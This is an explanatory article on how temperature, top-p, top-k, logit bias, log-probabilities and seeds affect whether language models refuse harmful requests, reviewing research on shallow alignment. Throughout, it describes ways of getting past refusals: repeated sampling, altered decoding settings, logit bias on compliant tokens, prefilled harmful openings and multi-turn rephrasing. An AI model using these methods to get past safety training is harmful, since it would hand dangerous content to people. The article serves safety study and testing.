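# How sampling settings, log-probabilities and API features affect the safety of language models

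## What do temperature, top-p, logit bias and log-probabilities do?

A large language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is, picking one, and repeating this until the answer ends. Sampling settings are numbers that control how the model picks, and the best known are temperature, top-p and top-k. Companies that offer models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests, have also let users raise or lower the probability of specific words, see the probabilities behind an answer, or make the answer follow a fixed format.

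Engineers built these controls for everyday purposes, such as making a story less repetitive or keeping the output readable by other programs. They can also affect safety, because a model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. It declines a harmful request by giving high probability to the words that begin a refusal, so a setting that changes how words are chosen can change whether the refusal appears.

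### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, meaning words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA at 32,000 tokens and that of GPT-4 at about 100,000. At every step the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

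$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it, so a single early token can change the probabilities of every token after it.

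Temperature scales the gaps between logits. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is $e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$, where $z$ is a token's logit and $T$ is the temperature, so a temperature below 1 widens the gap and a temperature above 1 narrows it. At any temperature above zero, the tokens stay in the same order and no probability reaches exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive.

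Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has only three possible first tokens. One begins a refusal (logit 5), one begins a compliant answer (logit 1) and one begins something else (logit 0). Real vocabularies are far larger, and many different tokens can begin a refusal, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Temperature | Refusal | Compliant start | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
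| 0.5 | 99.96% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The refusal is clearly the most likely start in every row, but the compliant start is about 330 times more likely at temperature 2 than at 0.5. The values in the last column grow even faster. A high temperature raises the probability of all unlikely tokens, including those that lead to nonsense, so the compliant start gets only some of the probability that the refusal loses.

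Developers ordinarily use temperature to make a model's output more consistent or more varied. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has advised them to keep it near 0 for analytical or multiple-choice tasks and near 1 for creative ones.

### Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero, and software usually treats a temperature of 0 as a request for it. vLLM, a program for running models on one's own hardware, does this. It also rejects requests for several greedy answers to the same prompt, since they would all be the same. In the three-token example, greedy decoding gives a refusal every time.

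In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that the most probable text is not necessarily the best. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue passages from the web using beam search, a method that looks for a continuation with high probability as a whole instead of judging one token at a time. The resulting text was bland and got stuck in loops, partly because each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable.

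Sampling from the full distribution, by contrast, produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues blamed what they called the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are likely enough to be sampled regularly. Once sampled, a bad token becomes part of the context for every later token.

Top-k and top-p both cut this tail off. Top-k keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ for which

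$$\sum_{i \in V^{(p)}} p_i \ge p$$

and rescales in the same way. The size of that set changes from step to step. After a phrase with one obvious continuation it may hold a single token; where hundreds of nouns would fit, it may hold hundreds. A fixed $k$ suits only one of these situations. If it is small, the text turns generic wherever many words would do, and if it is large, it lets in bad candidates wherever only one or two would. (A newer relative, min-p, drops every token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the top token's.)

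At temperature 1, the refusal of the harmful request has a probability of 97.6%. That alone meets a top-p threshold of 0.9, so top-p sampling drops the compliant start, and its probability becomes exactly zero. A top-k of 2 keeps the compliant start because it is the second most likely token, and rescaling raises its probability slightly, from 1.79% to 1.80%.

Temperature also changes the effect of top-p. If the software applies temperature first, the refusal has a probability of only 82.1% at temperature 2. This is below the top-p threshold of 0.9, so top-p also keeps the compliant start, which ends up with a probability of 11.9%, slightly more than it had with no cut-off. Top-p therefore does little to protect a refusal unless the refusal is already very likely.

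### Seeds, logit bias and log-probabilities

Sampling needs random numbers, and a seed is the number that starts the generator producing them. On a machine the user fully controls, the same seed, settings and text should give the same answer, so testers and programmers fix the seed when they want to repeat a result. Companies that host models promise less. Google picks a random seed by default, and with a fixed one the model only "makes a best effort" to repeat itself, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, has the same caveat and now marks the seed setting as deprecated. Anthropic has told its API users that Claude's answers were not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

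Logit bias lets the user add a number to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. A developer might use it to keep an unwanted word out of product descriptions or to restrict a classifier to its allowed labels. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and says that −100 should ban the token and 100 should force its selection, while values between −1 and 1 change its likelihood only slightly.

At temperature 1, adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e^b$. Raising the compliant start's logit from 1 to 6 multiplies its odds by about 148, so its probability rises from 1.8% to about 73% and the refusal's falls to about 27%. No temperature can make the compliant start more likely than the refusal, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. Logit bias also targets particular tokens, so it can make compliance more likely without adding nonsense,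 whereas a higher temperature makes both more likely.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. Some APIs return it for each token of the answer and for the likeliest alternatives at the same position. Developers read these numbers as a rough sign of confidence: a classifier that picked its label with probability 0.99 deserves less checking than one that picked it with 0.51. Researchers also use them to compare how likely a model finds two different texts. With a bias $b_i$ on each token (zero for most) and a temperature of 1, the log-probability is

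$$\log p_i = z_i + b_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}$$

Carlini and colleagues used a matrix form of this expression to describe the hosted APIs of the time, which returned only the few highest entries. They knew of no production model whose API returned all the logits.

Log-probabilities come close to that, however. The last term of the formula is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. In the example, with no bias, the three log-probabilities are about −0.02, −4.02 and −5.02. The gaps between them are 4 and 1, the same as between the logits. Someone who sees these numbers learns that a compliant start is possible and how much less likely it is than the refusal, even if every returned answer is a refusal.

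### Refusal training and how testers count failures

After its first stage of training, a model has only learned to continue text, and it may continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Developers then train it to decline by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. When a request looks harmful, this training raises the logits of tokens that begin a refusal and lowers the logits of tokens that begin a compliant answer, but it removes no tokens from the vocabulary. The training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. In that case, the first token sampled has a large effect on whether the model refuses or complies.

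To measure how well the training worked, testers send the model a set of harmful requests and pass each answer to a judge, which may be a person or another model. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, write the judge as a function $J(x, r)$ that equals 1 if the response $r$ to the prompt $x$ is a jailbreak, an answer that the safety training should have prevented, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of requests that score 1. If the tester draws $k$ answers to each of $N$ requests, a request counts as soon as any one of its answers does:

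$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le k} J(x_i, r_{ij})$$

The maximum is there because an attacker who wants dangerous instructions can draw many answers (repeated sampling) and keep only the one that helps. A compliant start with a probability of 1.8% comes up, on average, about once in 56 draws.

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because, as Lin and colleagues point out, researchers have never agreed on how to judge them. The choice of judge matters particularly at high temperatures, which produce gibberish, because a judge that only checks whether the model refused will count gibberish as a successful attack.

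### Who holds the controls

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its user runs the whole process, from logits to finished text, and so controls every setting. The inference program vLLM lets the user set temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, seeds and logit bias, restrict the answer to a list of allowed tokens, and bar particular words from it. It can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, and up to 16,384 answers to one request unless the user raises that limit. The user can also edit the code to change any limits the program imposes.

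A vendor that hosts a model keeps the logits on its own servers and returns the text, plus whatever else it chooses to expose. OpenAI offers temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p, logit bias, log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position and up to 128 answers per request, but not top-k. Not every model supports all of these, and support varies particularly among the newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some vendors are more restrictive. Anthropic, for example, returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.8 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. People who use a chatbot through a website or a phone app usually see none of these settings.

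This difference determines what a safety measure can achieve. A vendor can remove logit bias from its API for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can only recommend settings, so the model's protections must work even when users ignore those recommendations.

### What the settings usually are

Many models sample by default, and greedy decoding is often the tester's choice, though safety research can give the impression that models normally run greedily and that sampling is something an attacker switches on. Lin and colleagues observe that most jailbreak evaluations use only greedy decoding even though deployed systems sample. Greedy decoding is convenient for testers because it yields one answer per prompt, which a judge can score once, whereas sampling with a top-k of 10 allows up to $10^{20}$ different 20-token answers.

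Developers of open-weight models commonly include a file of recommended settings with the weights. Software tends to use these settings by default. For example, vLLM applies them if the file exists and the user has set nothing else, according to its guide *generative models*. The file for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct sets temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, as the hosting company Together AI notes in *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025).

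Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for the mode in which it reasons before answering. Qwen's *Quickstart* tells users not to decode greedily in that mode, because performance can suffer and the text can repeat endlessly, much like the looping Holtzman and colleagues described in GPT-2. For the later Qwen3.6, the recommended temperature for general tasks in that mode rose to 1.0, with top-p and top-k unchanged, according to the copy of the model's documentation in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*. Claude's default temperature has also been 1.0.

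Some defaults are stricter. One *generation config* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, turns sampling on with a temperature of 0.8 but sets top-p to 0.6 and top-k to 2, so each token is sampled from at most two candidates.

Whether sampling by default makes refusals fail more often depends on the settings. Under the Llama or Qwen settings, the compliant start in the three-token example would never appear, because the refusal reaches the top-p threshold on its own. It would sometimes appear under vLLM's fallback for models without a settings file, which is a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off. With a top-p of 0.95, the requests at risk are those where refusal starts hold less than 95% of the probability after temperature is applied. A greedy test cannot identify these requests, because it records the same refusal whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99.9%.

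## Why can a refusal depend on how the text is sampled?

Safety training leaves a compliant start possible, so sampling can sometimes produce one. This does little damage unless the model continues the harmful answer. According to the leading explanation, shallow alignment, the model usually does continue, because training changed the first few tokens of the answer and left the rest close to what the model would have written without it.

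### Harmful answers become unlikely, not impossible

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each unchanged harmful request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Half of the requests succeeded, according to a judge model that scored the content of the answers. The researchers took this as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

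In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found something similar in seven open-weight models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Some of those answers were probably fine, since about half of the test prompts were harmless and models sometimes refuse them by mistake.

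Safety-trained models' refusals are often concentrated in high-probability token sequences, so Lin and colleagues built a search tool that explores unlikely tokens, especially at the start of an answer.

A little arithmetic shows why the start matters so much. Let $x$ be the request and $h_1, h_2, \dots$ the tokens of a harmful answer. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

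Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case, that token has a probability of zero, but the rest of the answer would follow with certainty if it appeared. This model would seem perfectly safe in a test that examines only finished answers.

In the three-token example, the compliant start had a probability of 1.8% at temperature 1 and 11.1% at temperature 2. If the model goes on to give a harmful answer nine times out of ten after that start, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the overall risk per draw from about 1.6% to about 10%. If it instead returns to refusing 99 times out of 100, the risk rises from about 0.02% to 0.1%. These figures assume, as a simplification, that temperature doesn't affect the model's behaviour after the first token. Temperature can therefore be a serious problem for one model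 but not for another with the same first-token probabilities.

The token that decides whether the model refuses can come after the first one. For example, a refusal and a compliant answer can both begin with "I" and diverge a token or two later. The same arithmetic then applies from that point.

### The evidence for shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) first stated this explanation in full in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Others had noticed that fine-tuning changes the beginning of a text most, but Qi and colleagues connected this pattern to refusals and several known attacks. They compared two safety-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, with their base models, the versions trained only to continue text.

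For 330 harmful instructions, they collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then moved along each answer one token at a time, gave both models the same text up to that point, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

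Here $\pi$ is a model's probability for token $v$, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. The divergence is zero when the two models give each token the same probability. In both pairs it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to those of the model that had never learned to refuse.

In a second test, Qi and colleagues started base models' answers with a few words of refusal and let the models continue. If safety training mostly teaches a model how to open its answer, a base model given this opening should look safe too. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness, and only those with the highest score counted as harmful.

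| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B: harmful answers | Gemma 7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

These models had no safety training. They continued a refusal as a refusal because such sentences usually continue that way in ordinary text. Most of the measured benefit of safety training can therefore come from a small change to how responses begin, and the trained models' behaviour fits this. Llama 2 7B Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

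Qi and colleagues also explain why training would change little beyond the opening of an answer. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on answers it produces. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to correct what would follow one.

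The reverse test used a prefill, which is text that the user places at the start of the model's answer. Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time after 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect. The test shows what happens after a harmful start, but not how often sampling would lead to one. Another model wrote the prefilled text, and Llama might almost never have sampled it unaided.

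At normal sampling settings, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to almost none of the requests in the researchers' own benchmark. When they varied the temperature, top-k and top-p, it gave harmful answers to 54.9% of those requests and to 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests. After further training on examples that began harmfully and then turned back to a refusal, these rates fell to 11.3% and 1.0%.

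The gap between normal and varied settings exaggerates the effect of the settings. The normal settings were a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, and at that top-p, no other token can be sampled when a refusal token has a 60% probability. The attack also gets many attempts at each request, while the normal test gets one. The result after further training is more informative, because the training changed the model while the attack stayed the same. But some of the improvement could come from additional training on refusals in general, since about half of the safety examples contained no harmful opening.

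### Does safety training fit the default settings?

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced the attack that varies the sampling settings, proposed another explanation in 2023. They hypothesized that safety training fits the default sampling settings and works less well at others. This is plausible because reinforcement learning corrects answers that the model samples. If those answers all come from one setting, answers that are common only at another setting may go uncorrected.

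The original experiment could not establish that changing the sampling settings made the model more likely to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as drawing eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. The success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat was 89%. But a request with a 1% chance of success on each draw would succeed at least once in 392 draws about 98% of the time, even if the settings made no difference.

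Both hypotheses predict more failures at some unusual settings, so finding such failures does not show which is right. They differ in which settings they predict to be dangerous. If training fits the defaults, refusals should fail more often on either side of them, including at lower temperatures and under greedy decoding. If alignment is shallow, the defaults have no special status. Greedy decoding should then be safest wherever a refusal is the most likely opening, and the risk should grow as the settings give more probability to compliant openings.

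Under shallow alignment, a higher temperature can also make a refusal more likely if a compliant opening already ranks first. The average success rate over many requests can then stay flat while the rates for individual requests move in opposite directions. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, they saw roughly this pattern, with success on a single try staying near 20% at all but the highest temperatures.

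Prefills distinguish the hypotheses more clearly. If safety training had only fitted the default settings, Llama 2 7B Chat should still have refused at those settings when its answer was prefilled with a harmful opening, but it often did not. The hypotheses also suggest different remedies, which are training on answers sampled at many settings if the default-settings hypothesis is right, and teaching the model to recover from a bad start if alignment is shallow. Qi and colleagues taught a model to recover without varying the sampling settings during training, and it still became more resistant to changes in those settings.

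Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models at temperatures from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose answers received different labels across random seeds rose from 5.1% to 23.6% over that range, as shallow alignment would suggest. But full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, which is hard to explain by shallow alignment. A fit to the default settings does not explain it well either, since the default temperature for Qwen3, one of the four models, is 0.6. Larsen suggests that compliance fell because answers at temperature 1 were less coherent and engaged less with the request.

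Shallow alignment is the better-supported explanation overall, but both could be partly true. None of these studies tested this directly by training copies of one model on answers sampled at different settings, then checking whether the safest setting changed accordingly.

### Newer models and models that reason first

Models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled harmful answers in a range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and a smaller reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Prefilling 25 tokens generally reduced refusal rates on one benchmark from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would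 have counted a model that refused later, or in unusual words, as not refusing.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write a short assessment and a decision before each reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even before they had trained the models to use this format. As with the base models in 2024, a few words at the beginning were enough to determine what followed.

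A reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the first token of its visible answer, which gives it room to recover from a bad start. But the reasoning is sampled too, so chance can change the outcome at many more points.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that reasoning had little effect on whether four open-weight models refused, the largest of them GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict from each model's internal state at the first token of reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliant answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 would be guessing. The text of the first token was a poor predictor. After about 20% of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes, and switching reasoning on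 or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts.

This is only partly the same as shallow alignment, because a fifth of a long chain of reasoning is much more than a few tokens. And if the model's internal state largely settles the outcome before it samples any reasoning, sampling should make little difference for most requests.

Sampling can make a large difference for some prompts. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the sampled reasoning was affecting the decision. They also examined 32 prompts per model for which the choice of chain decided the outcome. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the chain was often enough to decide it. For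 one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, many of them clear-cut, while Yamaguchi and colleagues picked out the prompts where chance mattered. Those are also the prompts where changing the sampling settings could plausibly matter.

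Refusals can also disappear at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to track signs of refusal inside reasoning models. In poorly aligned models, the signal stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Those last tokens are mostly a fixed marker that closes the reasoning, so sampling can do little to cause the drop. The classifier was trained on harmful requests that were refused and harmless requests that were answered, so it may partly have tracked the subject of the request rather than refusal itself.

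There is little evidence on how sampling settings affect refusals in reasoning models. None of these three studies aimed to compare settings, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout. Howard and colleagues varied the temperature on recent models, but they cut off every answer at 128 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. All four studies used open-weight models, so they do not show whether the largest hosted reasoning models behave the same way.

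## How much do temperature, top-p and top-k change what open models refuse?

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changes how often open-weight models comply with harmful requests on average, but it makes them more likely to answer the same request differently on another try. Top-p and top-k determine which unlikely answers remain possible. Most of the detail comes from Larsen, who sent the same requests many times at several temperatures and counted how often the answers changed, and from Lin and colleagues, who searched for harmful answers that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

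### The same request, twenty times

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used them as written, without added jailbreak text. Four models answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers. Top-p and top-k were off. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

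The share of requests that received more than one label across the 20 answers ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Those figures mix the effects of temperature and chance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between the five seeds with temperature held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
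| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average rise in instability came between temperatures of 0 and 0.3. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 removes about half of the instability in Llama 3.1 and almost none in Qwen 3.

Many of these changes are fairly mild, because partial compliance includes answers that hedge and give only limited information. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, so that only changes to or from full compliance counted, the average share of requests with any change across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

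### Why variability can rise while compliance does not

Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, where the labels varied most. A higher temperature can make the model refuse some requests more often and others less often. These changes can cancel out in an average even though they all add to the count of changed labels.

Suppose a model complies with a request with probability $q$ and otherwise refuses. The chance that five answers include both outcomes is

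$$1 - q^5 - (1-q)^5$$

This is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1 and about 94% when $q$ is one half.

Suppose a model receives 100 requests. At temperature 0 it always complies with 4 of them and always refuses the other 96, so its compliance rate is 4%. At temperature 1 it complies with the first 4 only 60% of the time, complies with 16 of the others 10% of the time, and always refuses the other 80. Average compliance is still 4%, but if the model answers each request five times, about 10 requests get both compliant answers and refusals. If the model complied with the first 4 only 35% of the time, average compliance would drop to 3% and about 10 requests would still get mixed answers.

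The 16 requests that are no longer always refused matter more than the average to someone who can ask again. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, and estimated that half of those would yield one within about two tries. That estimate leaves out the other 87%, in which none of the 20 answers complied. Some would probably comply eventually, because 20 answers can easily miss a compliance rate below 5%.

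### Copyright requests and disagreeing judges

The instability is concentrated in requests where it's unclear what counts as harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and 89.3% of the 112 about copyright, such as requests for a copyrighted passage, were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. The models complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time. The share of unstable requests was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. Requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others.

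So the overall figures overstate how erratic the models are on the most dangerous requests. A model that reproduces a copyrighted passage on only some tries is inconsistent, but that is a different problem from sometimes explaining how to make a weapon.

The choice of judge also matters. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the same answers as Claude. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers overall, but much less on full compliance, the label that matters most. Claude labeled 2,915 answers fully compliant and Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,955, but only 1,417 answers got that label from both. Most answers are plain refusals, which are easy to agree on, so overall agreement can be high even when the judges often disagree about which answers are failures.

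Counting only answers on which both judges agreed reduced the share of requests with a changed label from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure judge error, because judges disagree about borderline answers, which an unstable model also tends to produce.

### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests changed label, even though greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Some of the changes came from the hardware and software that ran the models, and some came from the judge.

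Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of addition can change the last digit of the total. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch size. As a result, a prompt can produce different text alone than in a batch, even at temperature 0, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The difference in the logits is tiny, so it can change which token the model picks only where two tokens are almost tied for first place. All the later text then follows from the changed token.

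Rounding is only part of the cause, because the same additions in the same order always give the same total. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that the calculation is often exactly repeatable for a given batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, in describing their work, that the batch varies with what other people are sending to the server. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's statement that servers running on ordinary processors have the same problem as those running on graphics chips.

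These differences often change the wording of an answer but rarely change the decision to refuse. In Larsen's test, all five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 but only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated greedy runs on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes towards refusal were about as common as changes towards compliance.

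The rate may be even lower once a person checks the cases. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared greedy answers from three small models under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring flagged 63 possible changes, but Kadadekar read them and judged only 17 to be real, or about 0.16% of all cases. Most of the rest were refusals worded differently.

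Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected cases with software that keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. With ordinary software 22 labels changed, and with the modified software none did, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes. The test covered only models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and one person did all the checking.

Larsen's 5% to 12% is higher partly because a request counted if any of its five answers had a different label, and there were three possible labels. Errors by the judge, Claude, also raised it. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and Claude labelled them inconsistently for 9 of those requests. If Claude was as inconsistent on the other requests, its errors alone would produce about 51 changed labels, compared with the 81 that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. This rough extrapolation suggests that much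 of the model's apparent instability at temperature 0 came from the judge, which was sampling at temperature 1. The same check found only 1 inconsistency in 643 requests for Llama 3.1, so judge errors are a much less likely explanation for Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6%.

Hosted models can also refuse a request in some runs and answer it in others at temperature 0. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat was asked to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetic variation. It refused in 6 of 20 runs and gave a score in the others, and in a later round it refused in 3 of 20. These rates are far higher than the averages for open models, but they come from a single borderline request. Users of a hosted model also can't see whether batching or something else on the server caused the runs to differ.

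Anyone who runs an open model can remove this source of variation, but generation will be slower. The deterministic mode in the inference program SGLang slows it by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The mode also accepts a seed for each request, so answers sampled at higher temperatures are repeatable too.

### How many answers a test needs

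Larsen used the Llama judge's labels for the Llama 3.1 answers to work out how often a small sample gives the same verdict as all five answers at a given temperature. The verdict was the most common label.

| Temperature | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen therefore recommends sampling one answer per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. A test that mixes temperatures needs about ten answers per request, which agreed with the full set of 20 answers 97.8% of the time.

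This is sensible advice for learning what a model usually does, but it's much less useful for learning whether the model is safe. A request that draws two harmful answers and three refusals is labelled a refusal, and a smaller sample that gets the same label counts as correct. The percentages are also somewhat inflated, because the smaller sample is part of the larger one it has to match.

Detecting rare failures takes far more than five answers per request. If a model refuses a request five times out of five, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on that request is below about 45%. Three or five answers per request can still give a good estimate of the average failure rate across hundreds of requests, but they provide little information about any single request.

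### Larger and newer models

All four of Larsen's models have 12 billion parameters or fewer. In tests on larger and newer models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also has little effect on the average refusal rate.

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on 989 prompts about financial crime and misconduct. They counted an answer as harmful when at least two of three judge models rated it harmful.

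| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.4% |

In tests by Dimino and colleagues, the rate rose with temperature for eight of the nine models, but the average change from temperature 0 to 1 was only about one percentage point, roughly the sampling error on a single rate with 989 prompts. They still conclude that higher temperatures consistently make most models less safe. Letting an attacking model rephrase its request over several turns had a much larger effect, raising the rate for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B from 53.3% to 95.9% by the fifth round.

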